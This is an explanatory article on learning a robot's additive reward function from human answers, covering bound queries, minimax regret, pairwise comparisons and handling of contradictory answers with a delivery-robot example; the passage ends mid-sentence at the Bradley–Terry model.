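# Learning a robot's additive reward function from pairwise questions about concrete scenarios

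## What is an additive reward, and what do its weights mean?

A reward function gives a number to every action a robot could take in every situation, and a planning program uses those numbers to decide what the robot does. The numbers should match what the robot's user wants, but users seldom have such numbers ready, so researchers have looked for indirect ways to get them. One way is to ask a person which of two concrete scenarios is better, and infer the reward function from many such answers. This takes far fewer answers if the reward is additive, meaning it is a sum with one term for each measurable feature of the situation.

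For example, the user of a delivery robot in an office building wants it to avoid interrupting people, pushing through crowded corridors, and delivering parcels late. Each interruption has a penalty of p, each crowded corridor a penalty of c, and each minute of lateness a penalty of 1. The user's true values are p = 5 and c = 2.5, which the robot doesn't know at first and has to learn.

### The decision model

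The standard model for such sequential choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function r(s,a), a discount factor γ below 1, and a probability distribution over starting states. A state s is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the delivery robot, it would include the robot's position, the people in each corridor and the time at which the parcel is due. An action a is something the robot can do in that state, such as entering a corridor or waiting. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

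The reward r(s,a) scores taking action a in state s and nothing that comes later. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its long-term value V(s) adds up the present reward and the expected later rewards, with later ones shrunk by γ at each step:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The best policy has the highest expected value.

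An action with a higher immediate reward can have a lower long-term value. Suppose the robot stands at a junction. Entering the crowded corridor gives an immediate reward of −2.5 and gets the parcel there on time. Entering the quiet corridor gives an immediate reward of 0, but there is a 30% chance that a door at its far end is locked, which would make the parcel ten minutes late. The quiet corridor has the higher immediate reward, but the crowded corridor has the higher long-term value, −2.5 against −3 (ignoring the discount, which hardly matters over so short a trip). Regan and Boutilier point out that people who judge scenarios may easily confuse reward with value.

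In principle, a robot can learn the transition probabilities by watching what happens, but it can't observe rewards in the same way. Regan and Boutilier note that a domain's dynamics tend to be stable while rewards vary from user to user, and they call the "observability" of reward a convenient fiction of the reinforcement-learning literature. A more recent paper, *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), defines its MDP so that only the human user knows the reward r.

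### Features and the additive form

A plain table of rewards needs an entry for every state and action, which is hopeless for any realistic robot. The usual remedy is to describe states and actions by features. A feature φᵢ(s,a) is a measurable property, such as minutes late or the number of people interrupted. An MDP whose states consist of such separate variables goes by the name of a factored MDP. An additive reward then has the form

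r(s,a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s,a)

where the weight wᵢ is the amount that one unit of feature i adds to the reward. Costs enter as negative weights, so the delivery robot's reward is

r = −5 × (people interrupted) − 2.5 × (crowded corridors) − 1 × (minutes late).

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses the same form for an autonomous car. The reward has seven features, including the car's speed, its distance to other cars and its position relative to the lane centre. The weights distinguish one driving style from another.

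A weighted sum is a special case of an additive reward. In the general form, r = Σ fᵢ(φᵢ), each feature has its own local function, which need not be linear. For example, a user who doesn't mind the first five minutes of lateness but minds every later minute can still have an additive reward. Boutilier (2014), in the university lecture slides *2534 Lecture 3*, illustrates the general form with the choice of a car. Red scores 1.0 on colour, two doors score 1.0 on doors, and 280 horsepower scores 0.7 on power. The scaling factors for colour, doors and power are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so a car with all three features has utility 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

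Five features with four possible values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A table without structure needs a number for each combination, while the general additive form needs only 5 × 4 = 20 local values. If every local function is a straight line through zero, five weights are enough.

Additivity also simplifies the questions. When two scenarios have the same value for a feature, that feature's term cancels out of the comparison. A question about whether one interruption is worse than a four-minute delay can therefore omit the corridor if it is the same in both scenarios, and the answer holds for every corridor. Without additivity, the answer might hold only for the particular corridor in those scenarios.

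### What additivity rules out

This convenience depends on a condition about the user's preferences, which decision analysts call additive independence. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965) defined it in terms of gambles, and *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) treats it at textbook length. A lottery is a gamble over fully described outcomes with known probabilities. Its marginal for a feature is the set of probabilities it gives to that feature's values, ignoring the other features. Additive independence holds if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same marginals for every feature.

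A person with an additive utility function may care how often each bad thing happens, but cannot care which bad things happen together. Boutilier gives an example with two lotteries over two attributes, each with two values. In both lotteries, the first attribute's values have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the second attribute's values have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The values combine differently, though, so one pairing has probability zero in the first lottery and 0.12 in the second. A person with an additive utility function must be indifferent between the two lotteries.

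A full test needs only 50–50 gambles of a single pattern, not every such pair of lotteries. Fishburn (1970) has the reader show this in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, in an exercise about the cost and completion time of a bridge. In one such pair for the delivery robot, gamble A is a coin toss between a delivery that both interrupts someone and uses a crowded corridor, and a delivery that does neither. Gamble B is a coin toss between a delivery that only interrupts someone and one that only uses the crowded corridor. Both gambles carry a half chance of an interruption and a half chance of a crowded corridor, and with the user's true costs, both have an expected cost of 3.75.

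Indifference between A and B yields the additive form in two lines. Write u for the utility of an outcome. Since the probabilities are all one half, indifference means

u(both) + u(neither) = u(interruption only) + u(corridor only)

and therefore

u(both) = u(interruption only) + u(corridor only) − u(neither).

The utility of the combination follows from the utilities of its parts. Boutilier's proof sketch is the same argument for arbitrary values of two attributes, with a fixed reference outcome in place of "neither". Fishburn's 1965 theorem covers any number of attributes and does not require numerical attributes or a continuous utility function.

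Now suppose that an interruption in the middle of a crowd is especially embarrassing, so that the two together carry a penalty of 10 instead of 7.5. Gamble A then has an expected penalty of 5 and gamble B still has 3.75, so the user prefers B. An additive reward has no term for this interaction between the two features, so no pair of weights can reproduce the penalties 0, 5, 2.5 and 10.

Two weaker conditions are easily mistaken for this one. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines both. A set of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the person's ranking of sure outcomes that differ only in those features does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. It is utility independent if the same holds for their ranking of lotteries. Utility independence implies preferential independence, but the converse can fail. The user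 with the cost of 10 satisfies both conditions for interruptions and corridors, because in either kind of corridor they prefer no interruption to an interruption, and a smaller chance of one to a larger chance. Yet their reward is not additive. So when a user says "I always prefer fewer interruptions", the robot's designer cannot conclude that interruptions have one fixed cost.

How often real preferences satisfy additive independence is an empirical question. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) credits additive utility functions with "enormous computational advantages" and describes additive independence as "rather strict". Both judgements seem fair. An MDP ranks policies by expected reward, so r plays the role that utility plays in a lottery, and the condition carries over to sequential decisions. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for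 Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier accordingly assume additive independence for rewards in factored MDPs. Adding a few interaction terms relaxes this assumption but leaves more numbers to learn.

### Units, scale and offset

A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. Interruptions have a weight of 5, minutes of delay 1, and crowded corridors 2.5, so one interruption is as bad as five minutes' delay or two crowded corridors. These ratios are rates of exchange between features, and the user's choices reveal them. This user would choose a delivery that arrives four minutes late over one that interrupts someone, but would accept the interruption to avoid a six-minute delay.

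A weight is a rate per unit, so it changes with the unit. A weight of −1 per minute of lateness becomes −1/60 if the programmer measures lateness in seconds and −60 if in hours, though the user's preferences stay the same. The size of a weight therefore doesn't show how important a feature is. An interruption has five times the weight of a minute of lateness, but a parcel that arrives thirty minutes late lowers the reward six times as much as one interruption.

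Decision analysts often avoid the problem of units by giving each local function a range from 0 (worst value) to 1 (best value) and multiplying it by a scaling factor, with all the factors summing to one. Boutilier's car example has this form. The factor then measures how much a swing from worst to best matters, so it depends on what counts as worst. Suppose a delivery involves at most one interruption and one crowded corridor. If lateness runs from 0 to 10 minutes, the three swings are worth 5, 2.5 and 10, and lateness has a scaling factor of 10/17.5, or 0.57. If lateness can reach 30 minutes, its factor rises to 30/37.5, or 0.80, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. The question "how important is punctuality to you, as a percentage?" therefore has no definite answer unless the range is given.

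Pairwise answers also leave the reward's scale and offset undetermined. If every reward r(s,a) is replaced by k·r(s,a) + b, where k is positive and b is any constant, b cancels when two scenarios are compared. The difference between their rewards is multiplied by k, so it keeps its sign. A person who always picks the scenario with the higher reward therefore gives the same answers under both reward functions, and no number of such answers can determine k or b. Because k is arbitrary, the penalty for a minute can be set to 1 by convention, which leaves only p and c to learn.

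Multiplying the reward by k never changes the robot's best policy, because it multiplies the value of every policy by k. Whether adding the constant b can change the best policy depends on the length of the task. In the infinite-horizon discounted MDP of Regan and Boutilier, every policy collects b at every step, and the sum b + γb + γ²b + … equals b/(1 − γ). The new value of each policy is therefore k·V(s) + b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the constant adds 20b to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true if every task lasts a fixed number of steps.

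Adding a constant b to the reward of every step can change which behavior is best when the robot's choices affect how soon the task ends. Suppose, again without discounting, that a short route takes two steps through a crowded corridor and arrives on time, for a total of −2.5, while a long route takes six steps and arrives four minutes late, for a total of −4. The short route is better. If every step earns an extra 1, the totals become −0.5 and +2, and the robot takes the long route because it collects the bonus more often. The constant is in effect a weight on an extra feature, the number of steps. The problem disappears if the model has the robot remain after delivery in a final state that also earns b at every step, forever, with a discount factor below 1. Because b is added once per step, answers to questions comparing whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) are unaffected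 by it only if the two trajectories are equally long.

### Why people do not simply write the weights down

Choosing even a few weights by hand can be difficult. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) explain in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that the reward has to work in many environments, and the designer often goes through many rounds of tuning to get there. Basu and colleagues add that a hand-written reward often omits something that becomes important only in a new situation. They also argue that the end user, not the designer, should choose what to optimise.

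Asking the user for the weights is also difficult. Regan and Boutilier cite a long-standing finding of decision analysis that people find it extremely hard to state the strength of their preferences as precise numbers. Boutilier's slides give the example of a corporate buyer who wants to avoid giving one supplier, Joe, too much business. To set the weight, the software needs an answer to "What would you pay to reduce Joe's share by 1%?", which buyers struggle to give. In practice they limit Joe's share, look at the new total cost, and adjust the limit, often hundreds of times. Irrelevant numbers can also influence the amounts people state. In an experiment that Boutilier recounts, business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security number before bidding for wine and chocolate, and those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120% more than the others.

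It is also risky to infer the weights from what people do themselves. Basu and colleagues report from their earlier work that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one. When users compare two concrete trajectories, they don't have to state a number or demonstrate the behavior themselves. Basu and colleagues consider comparisons much easier for users than demonstrations, but far less informative, since each answer only picks one of two options.

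## What did the first systems ask people, and what did they find?

If users can't write the weights down, a program can try to find them by asking. That requires deciding what a question looks like, which question comes next, and when to stop. In their 2009 paper, Regan and Boutilier treated reward specification as preference elicitation, decision analysts' term for drawing out a person's preferences through a series of questions. Earlier work on one-off decisions had shown that a program can often find the best option, or nearly the best, with only a rough idea of what the user wants. Regan and Boutilier expected the same of MDPs, where the dynamics also help. If every route through the basement is worse than some other route under all the rewards the user could plausibly have, the robot can stay out of the basement without learning exactly how bad it is.

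### Asking whether a reward exceeds a bound

Their program starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward of each state and action. It asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?", where b lies between the two bounds. The program raises the lower bound to b if the user says yes, and lowers the upper bound to b if the user says no. If the user answers "I'm not sure", the program can take the reward to be within a small distance ε of b. The program can ask about any state and action, including ones the robot has never encountered, so the robot doesn't have to try bad actions to learn how bad they are.

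Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut through a meeting room, which interrupts a meeting but delivers the parcel on time. The robot knows only that the penalty p for an interruption lies between 0 and 12, so the reward of the shortcut lies between −12 and 0. The middle of that range is −6, so the bound query is "Is the reward of the shortcut at least −6?"

Regan and Boutilier consider this less demanding because it doesn't ask for the exact reward. Still, few people have a feel for what a reward of −6 means. They point out that the number can be replaced with a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between one outcome for certain and a lottery over two others. Say a perfect delivery has a reward of 0 and one that arrives twelve minutes late has a reward of −12. A coin toss between them has an expected reward of −6. The program can ask, "Would you rather have a delivery that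 interrupts a meeting, or a coin toss between a perfect delivery and one that arrives twelve minutes late?" The user, whose true p is 5, prefers the interruption, and this answer shows that p is at most 6. The program can test a different bound by changing the odds. For example, with a 75% chance of the perfect delivery, the lottery has an expected reward of −3.

The translation from number to gamble holds only if people judge lotteries by their expected utility. Hines and Larson, in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, cite strong evidence from psychology that people may systematically deviate from this. They turn to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains. In the example, a user with p = 8 who dislikes gambling might choose the certain interruption, although its reward of −8 is below the coin toss's expected reward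 of −6. The program would then conclude that p is at most 6 and permanently rule out the true value, because it treats each answer as a hard constraint. Regan and Boutilier knew that answers can be noisy and listed handling them as future work.

### Acting on an incomplete reward

Even after many answers, a set R of reward functions usually remains possible. The robot must pick a policy without knowing which member of R is the true one. To do this, Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage had suggested but not endorsed.

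Each policy has a list of visitation frequencies f(s,a), which give the discounted number of times that the robot can expect to take action a in state s. The value of the policy is then a plain sum, r·f, of every reward times its frequency. Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret in three stages:

Regret(f, r) = maxᵍ (r·g) − r·f

MaxRegret(f) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r)

MinimaxRegret = min over f of MaxRegret(f)

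In the first line, g ranges over all policies, so regret is the value the robot loses by following f instead of the best policy for the true reward r. The second line takes the maximum regret of f over all rewards still possible in R. The third picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If that maximum is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ in expected value, whichever reward in R is the user's.

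Suppose the robot's only alternative to the shortcut is a detour that interrupts nobody but arrives seven minutes late, for a reward of −7. Before any question, p could be anything from 0 to 12. If the robot takes the shortcut, the worst case is p = 12, where the detour would have been better by 5. If it takes the detour, the worst case is p = 0, where the shortcut would have been better by 7, so the shortcut has the lower maximum regret. The robot can do better by choosing at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability 7/12, its expected loss is at most 2.92 at either extreme.

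Most earlier work on robust planning used the maximin criterion, which picks the policy with the highest value in its own worst case. In the example, maximin picks the detour because −7 is better than −12. Regan and Boutilier object that maximin makes policies too conservative. Minimax regret counts a bad outcome against a policy only to the extent that another policy would have done better under the same reward. For the user with p = 5, the maximin robot loses 2 in reward on every delivery because it guards against a penalty of 12.

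The program then asks its one question, whether p is at most 6. When the user says yes, the shortcut is better than the detour for every remaining value of p, so its maximum regret falls to zero. Although p could still be anything from 0 to 6, the robot has found the best policy and can stop asking.

The minimax-regret policy is harder to find in a larger MDP. The imagined adversary who picks the worst reward must choose one reward function and keep it, but dynamic programming, the usual way to solve MDPs, works backwards one step at a time and would let the adversary choose a different reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier alternate between two optimisations. One finds the best policy against a short list of objections, each consisting of a possible reward and the policy that is best for it. The other finds the worst objection to that policy and adds it to the list. In the example, the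 program might start with the shortcut and find the objection "p = 12, take the detour". The detour has zero regret against this objection alone, so it becomes the next policy. The second optimisation then finds the objection "p = 0, take the shortcut". The best policy against both objections is the 7/12 mixture, and the procedure stops because no worse objection exists.

### Choosing the next question

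Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. Both put b in the middle of the chosen reward's interval, so either answer halves it. Under the "halve largest gap" rule, the program asks about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. Under the "current solution" rule, it multiplies each gap by the larger of two visitation frequencies, one from the current minimax-regret policy f and one from the adversary's policy g. It then asks about the reward with the largest product.

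For example, suppose the reward for entering the loading bay has a gap of 10, but f visits the bay 0.01 times in expectation and g visits it 0.02 times. The reward for passing an office has a gap of 4, but f passes the office 1.5 times in expectation and g passes it 3 times. Under the first rule, the program asks about the loading bay. Under the second, the loading bay scores 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and the office scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the program asks about the office.

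The second rule makes sense because regret is the difference between r·g and r·f, so a reward that neither policy collects contributes nothing to it, however uncertain that reward is. The adversary's policy has to count as well as the robot's, since the robot may be avoiding a place only because it doesn't know how good the place is. The rule covers only the next question, not a sequence of questions, but it takes little computation.

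### What the simulations found

Regan and Boutilier tested these ideas on simulated users instead of people. They chose a true reward function for each simulated user, gave the program only random bounds on it, and used the true function to generate every answer. The answers therefore had none of the errors that people might make when they are tired or confuse reward with long-term value. The tests measure how well the program uses correct answers, but not whether people can give them.

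The first test used 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions each, so each MDP had 50 unknown rewards. From any state, each action could lead to only a few other states. Regan and Boutilier paired each criterion, minimax regret and maximin, with each of the two question rules. After every answer they measured the policy's maximum regret, its guaranteed value, and its true regret, which is the loss under the hidden reward.

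Minimax regret combined with the current-solution rule did extremely well on all three measures. On average it took fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per unknown reward, to find a policy with a maximum regret of zero. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. By comparison, narrowing all 50 intervals to under 1% of their original width would take seven halvings each, or 350 questions.

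The current-solution rule saved questions by leaving most of the reward unknown. It asked nothing about most state-action pairs and as many as eight questions about a few important ones, enough to shrink an interval to 1/256 of its width by repeated halving. By the end, it had cut the total width of the intervals only to 67.8% of its starting value, while the halve-largest-gap rule had cut it to 15.6%. The current-solution rule nevertheless produced the better policy for most of the run.

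Surprisingly, except at the very start, the minimax-regret program with the current-solution rule also had a higher guaranteed value than the maximin programs, which were designed to maximise it. It had asked about the rewards that mattered, and this better information raised the guaranteed value more than using the maximin criterion did. This is good evidence that the choice of question matters, at least where the answers are reliable.

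The second test came from autonomic computing, the design of computer systems that manage themselves. In *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Das and colleagues had studied how the parts of such a system can settle conflicts over resources, motivated by the case of a data centre. Regan and Boutilier built a small version of this problem with two servers, three levels of client demand per server and three units of resource. There are nine combinations of demand and ten ways to allocate the resources, so the MDP has 90 states. Each action chooses one of the ten allocations, which makes 900 state-action pairs.

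With the current-solution rule and minimax regret, maximum regret and true regret both fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four rewards. On average, the program asked about 106.5 different state-action pairs, or 12% of the total, while the maximin program with the same question rule asked about just over 68%. Regan and Boutilier attribute the low number of questions per reward to the extra structure of the problem.

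Even outside the simulation, the respondent in this domain would be a server, not a person. The server can work out the value of an allocation only by running an intensive optimisation, so the case for asking few questions is the same as with people. But the worry about what a person can judge doesn't arise, because a server can presumably give a number once it has computed one.

Asking fewer questions requires more computation between them. The computation needed for exact minimax regret grew so quickly with the number of states that Regan and Boutilier considered it feasible only for small MDPs. An approximation that drops a whole-number restriction from the calculation was much faster, with an average error well under 10%, and took under three seconds each time in the autonomic computing test. The halve-largest-gap rule uses the calculation only to decide when to stop, not to choose questions,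 so a program could run the calculation after every few answers.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, a companion paper from 2011, Regan and Boutilier reduced the waiting time further. They work with the set of policies that are best for at least one reward still possible. Any other policy is dominated, so the adversary never has a reason to use it. As the answers shrink the set of rewards, more policies become dominated, as the detour did once the robot knew that p was at most 6. The program can discard these and use the space for new policies that matter for the remaining rewards. Computing all the undominated policies is often too slow, so they also give an algorithm that adds policies one at a time and reports an upper bound on the remaining error. In tests on random MDPs, this error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1%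 after 2,000. The system still asked bound queries about one state-action pair at a time.

### One feature at a time

The autonomic computing test also shows how many extra unknowns a program must track when it ignores the additive structure of a reward. The reward in that MDP is the sum of the two servers' utilities, minus a penalty for moving resources between them. Each server's utility depends only on its own demand, which has three levels, and its own allocation, which runs from zero to three units. If the penalties are known, that leaves 12 numbers to learn per server, or 24 in all. The 2009 program instead kept separate bounds for all 900 state-action pairs and asked about more than a hundred of them.

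Regan and Boutilier studied additive rewards in their other 2011 paper, *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*. They developed rules for choosing questions when the rewards satisfy additive independence, and exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies when such a reward is only partly known.

An additive reward consists of local functions and scaling factors, like the utility in Boutilier's car example, and each part has its own type of question. Local questions are about the values of a single feature, and global questions are about how much one feature matters relative to the others.

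A local question about lateness could be, "Would you rather have a parcel ten minutes late for certain, or a gamble with a 70% chance that it is on time and a 30% chance that it is thirty minutes late?" Everything else about the delivery is the same in all three cases, and with an additive reward the question doesn't have to mention it. The program adjusts the 70% until the user no longer cares which option they get. That probability is the local value of ten minutes' lateness, on a scale where thirty minutes late scores 0 and being on time scores 1. If every minute is equally bad, the value is 20/30, or 0.67. If the user doesn't mind the first five minutes and every minute after that is equally bad, it is 20/25, or 0.80. The program can learn the shape of a feature's contribution this way before it knows anything about the other features.

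The global questions then put the features on a common scale. Suppose the worst possible delivery interrupts one person, passes through one crowded corridor and arrives ten minutes late. For the user with p = 5 and c = 2.5, its total reward is −17.5. To find the scaling factor for lateness, the program describes a delivery that arrives on time but interrupts someone and uses the crowded corridor, which is worth −7.5 to this user. As an alternative, it offers a gamble between a perfect delivery and the worst one. The two options are worth the same when the perfect delivery has a probability of 0.57, and this probability is the scaling factor for lateness over the range from zero to ten minutes.

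Both kinds of question also work in yes-or-no form, so the user needn't name a probability. Write u(m) for the contribution of m minutes' lateness to the reward. A user who prefers the certain ten minutes to the 70–30 gamble has told the program that

u(10) ≥ 0.7 u(0) + 0.3 u(30).

This is a linear inequality in the unknown contributions, and so is the answer to a global question. Either one can narrow the set R just as the answer to a bound query does, and minimax regret means the same thing as before.

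Fixing the ends of each local scale also leaves fewer numbers to learn. In the earlier example, with five features of four values each, the best and worst values of each feature score 1 and 0 by definition, so only 10 of the 20 local values are unknown. The five scaling factors sum to one, so four of them are free, which makes 14 numbers in total. Most of the questions are about a single feature, which helps because people have trouble keeping more than five or six features in mind at once. The global questions mention every feature, but there are few of them and they use only the best and worst values.

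Regan and Boutilier evaluated their methods in autonomic computing and assistive technology. The abstract doesn't include the number of questions or the source of the answers, so we can't tell from it whether people find these questions easier than bound queries. This matters more in assistive technology than in a data centre, because the preferences in assistive technology belong to people.

### Comparing two whole scenarios

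Regan and Boutilier had themselves suggested in 2009 that bound queries were only a starting point. The alternatives they considered included asking users to compare whole policies, which they thought mentally demanding, or trajectories, which may contain irrelevant detail. They thought a summary that counts the events affecting the reward might be clearer. For the delivery robot, such a summary could read "one interruption, no crowded corridors, two minutes late".

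*Monte Carlo preference elicitation for learning additive reward functions* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) brought the additive reward to a robotics audience at the IEEE symposium on robot and human interactive communication in Paris. It uses pairwise questions about concrete scenarios. Monte Carlo methods work from random samples, in this case samples of the scenarios a robot might face. The paper's bibliographic record does not describe the people asked, the formats compared or the results.

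Suppose the program draws two deliveries at random. In one, the robot interrupts one person and arrives two minutes late. In the other, it interrupts nobody, passes through two crowded corridors and arrives four minutes late. The user's true rewards for these are −7 and −9, so the user picks the first. If p is the penalty for interrupting a person and c is the penalty for a crowded corridor, the program learns that p + 2 is less than 2c + 4, so p is less than 2c + 2. This doesn't bound either p or c alone. If p initially ranges from 0 to 12 and c from 0 to 6, the answer rules out about a third of the combinations. A bound query at the midpoint of p rules out half, though a better-chosen pair of deliveries could do as well. Combining many such inequalities into weights, especially when some of the answers are wrong, is a separate problem.

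Other work moved away from numerical questions at about the same time. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), the program starts with only the order of the rewards, from worst to best, and not their sizes. It begins computing a policy anyway, and asks a human tutor to compare two sequences of rewards only when it can't determine which is better and needs the answer to continue, so the planning determines which questions it asks.

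The three kinds of question require different judgements. A bound query asks the user to place one complete scenario above or below a number. Phrasing it as a standard gamble removes the number, but the user then has to consider three complete scenarios and a probability. A local question about an additive reward also involves three outcomes and a probability, but the outcomes differ in only one feature. A pairwise question has two scenarios and no probability, but the user has to weigh several features against each other at once, which gets harder as the scenarios differ in more ways.

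The pairwise question seems the easiest for ordinary users to answer, at least if the two scenarios differ in only two or three features. Because it doesn't involve lotteries, it also avoids the objection that people don't judge them by expected utility. The drawback is that a robot that plans in an MDP does have to choose between lotteries. At the junction described earlier, for example, it had to choose between a crowded corridor with a certain penalty of 2.5 and a quiet one with a 30% chance of a penalty of 10. The crowded corridor had the lower expected penalty.

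A second user's annoyance with a delivery might grow as the square root of its total penalty. This user would answer every pairwise question about deliveries with certain outcomes as the first user does. Yet this user's expected annoyance is 1.58 in the crowded corridor and 0.95 in the quiet one, so they would want the robot to take the quiet one. A program that learned p and c from comparisons of deliveries with certain outcomes would send the robot through the crowd for both users. A standard gamble could distinguish the two users if they answered it as expected utility theory assumes.

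## How do the answers become weights?

Each pairwise answer gives the robot a linear inequality in the weights. A handful of these can narrow the possible weights to a small region if every answer is right. Since people make mistakes, many methods replace the inequalities with probabilities.

### Answers as inequalities

Write φ(A) for the list of feature values in scenario A and w for the list of weights, so that the reward of A is w·φ(A). With interruptions listed first, then crowded corridors and minutes late, the delivery robot has w = (−p, −c, −1). Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, start from a user who makes no mistakes. Such a user prefers A to B exactly when

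w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

The difference φ(A) − φ(B), written ψ, contains everything we can learn about the weights from the question. For example, a delivery that goes through a crowd and arrives three minutes late has the features (0, 1, 3), and one that interrupts someone and arrives one minute late has (1, 0, 1). The difference is ψ = (−1, 1, 2). If the user picks the delivery through the crowd, then p − c − 2 > 0, so p > c + 2.

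The equation w·ψ = 0 is a line in the plane of possible values of c and p, or a flat surface if there are more weights. The answer shows which side the true weights lie on, and each side is a half-space. After several answers, the weights must lie in the overlap of several half-spaces, which is a polytope (a polygon in two dimensions). Regan and Boutilier describe the remaining possible rewards in the same way, as all r with Ar ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of b hold one constraint. Minimax regret therefore works with pairwise answers as well as bound queries.

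Suppose the user, whose true values are p = 5 and c = 2.5, answers three questions correctly:

| The user prefers | to | Inequality | True gap in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| three minutes late through a crowd | an interruption and one minute late | p > c + 2 | 0.5 |
| an interruption, on time | six minutes late | p < 6 | 1 |
| one minute late | a crowd, on time | c > 1 | 1.5 |

These inequalities leave a triangle of possible weights, bounded by the lines c = 1, p = 6 and p = c + 2, with corners (c, p) at (1, 3), (1, 6) and (4, 6). The centre of the triangle, the average of its corners, is (2, 5), and the true weights are (2.5, 5). Taking the centre as the estimate gives the right penalty for an interruption and a penalty for crowds that is 0.5 too low. If c could initially be anything from 0 to 6 and p anything from 0 to 12, the three answers have reduced the area of possible weights from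 72 to 4.5, or a sixteenth.

The robot can now answer some new questions by itself. Linear programming finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, and over a bounded polytope that value occurs at a corner. For example, a delivery that passes through a crowd and arrives four minutes late is better than one with two interruptions by 2p − c − 4, which equals 1, 7 and 4 at the three corners. The difference is therefore positive throughout the triangle, so the robot can infer the user's preference without asking. It can't infer whether the user prefers an interruption to a four-minute delay, because p − 4 ranges from −1 to 2.

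### Comparing policies with the same inequalities

This test works for whole policies because long-term value is also linear in the weights. At the junction described earlier, the crowded corridor has the expected features (0, 1, 0). The quiet one has (0, 0, 3), since a 30% chance of arriving ten minutes late is an average delay of three minutes. The crowded corridor is better if c is below 3. Within the triangle, c runs from 1 to 4, so the robot can't be sure which corridor is better, although c is above 3 in only a ninth of the triangle's area.

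In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini represent the possible reward functions as a polytope and build this kind of test into value iteration, a standard algorithm that solves an MDP by repeatedly updating the value of each state. A later paper, *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, describes the steps. The program starts with k ordered reward levels and sets the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. For each action, it computes a vector of the expected discounted number of times the robot will receive each level. To compare two actions, it uses a linear program to minimize the first action's value minus the second's over all rewards still possible. If the minimum is zero or more, the first action is always at least as good. Otherwise, the program tests whether the second is always at least as good as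 the first. If neither test gives an answer, it asks the tutor and adds the reply as a new constraint. A typical question is "r₁ + r₃ ≥ 2r₂?", which means "are one reward of the lowest level and one of the third level together at least as good as two of the second?"

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the program finds an optimal policy after at most polynomially many questions in the size of the problem, but that can still be far too many for a person to answer. *Reducing the Number of Queries* warns that the original procedure isn't designed to keep the number down and may require prohibitive effort from the tutor. The vectors also contain expected counts, which are usually fractions, and a question about 0.3 interruptions is harder to picture than one about a concrete delivery.

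### Contradictory answers

The proof also assumes that the tutor never makes a mistake. As with bound queries, a single mistake can permanently exclude the true weights, and the robot may not detect it. Suppose the user misreads a question and picks an interruption over a four-minute delay. The program adds the constraint p < 4, which shrinks the triangle to one with corners (1, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 4). The true weights lie outside this triangle, but nothing reveals the mistake because all four answers are consistent with each other.

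Other mistakes leave no possible weights. If the user picks a seven-minute delay over an interruption, the program gets p > 7, which contradicts p < 6. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier note in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* that the polytope of possible weights may easily become empty when a tutor reports reversed preferences.

A common remedy is linear programming with slack. Each answer i gets a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which the weights may violate it. If ψᵢ is the features of the preferred scenario minus those of the rejected one, the program solves

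minimise Σ ξᵢ  subject to  w·ψᵢ ≥ −ξᵢ  and  ξᵢ ≥ 0

The program finds the weights that violate the answers by the smallest total amount. If the answers are consistent, every slack is zero and the solutions are all the points in the polytope, including its boundary. The scale of the weights has to be fixed beforehand, here by setting a minute's penalty to 1. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the constraints.

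If the answers are p < 6 and p > 7, which contradict each other, any p between 6 and 7 has a total slack of 1, while the true p = 5 has a total slack of 2. If the program repeats the six-minute question and the user again prefers the interruption, each unit of p above 6 adds twice as much slack, and the best solution is p = 6. The mistake still pulls the estimate away from 5, but the two correct answers keep it at the edge of the original triangle. Slack is measured in units of reward, so a mistake about two nearly equal deliveries adds little, which seems right. However, the linear program doesn't show how confident the robot should be in the resulting weights.

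### Answers as probabilities

A response model gives the probability of each answer for any given weights. The most common one is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

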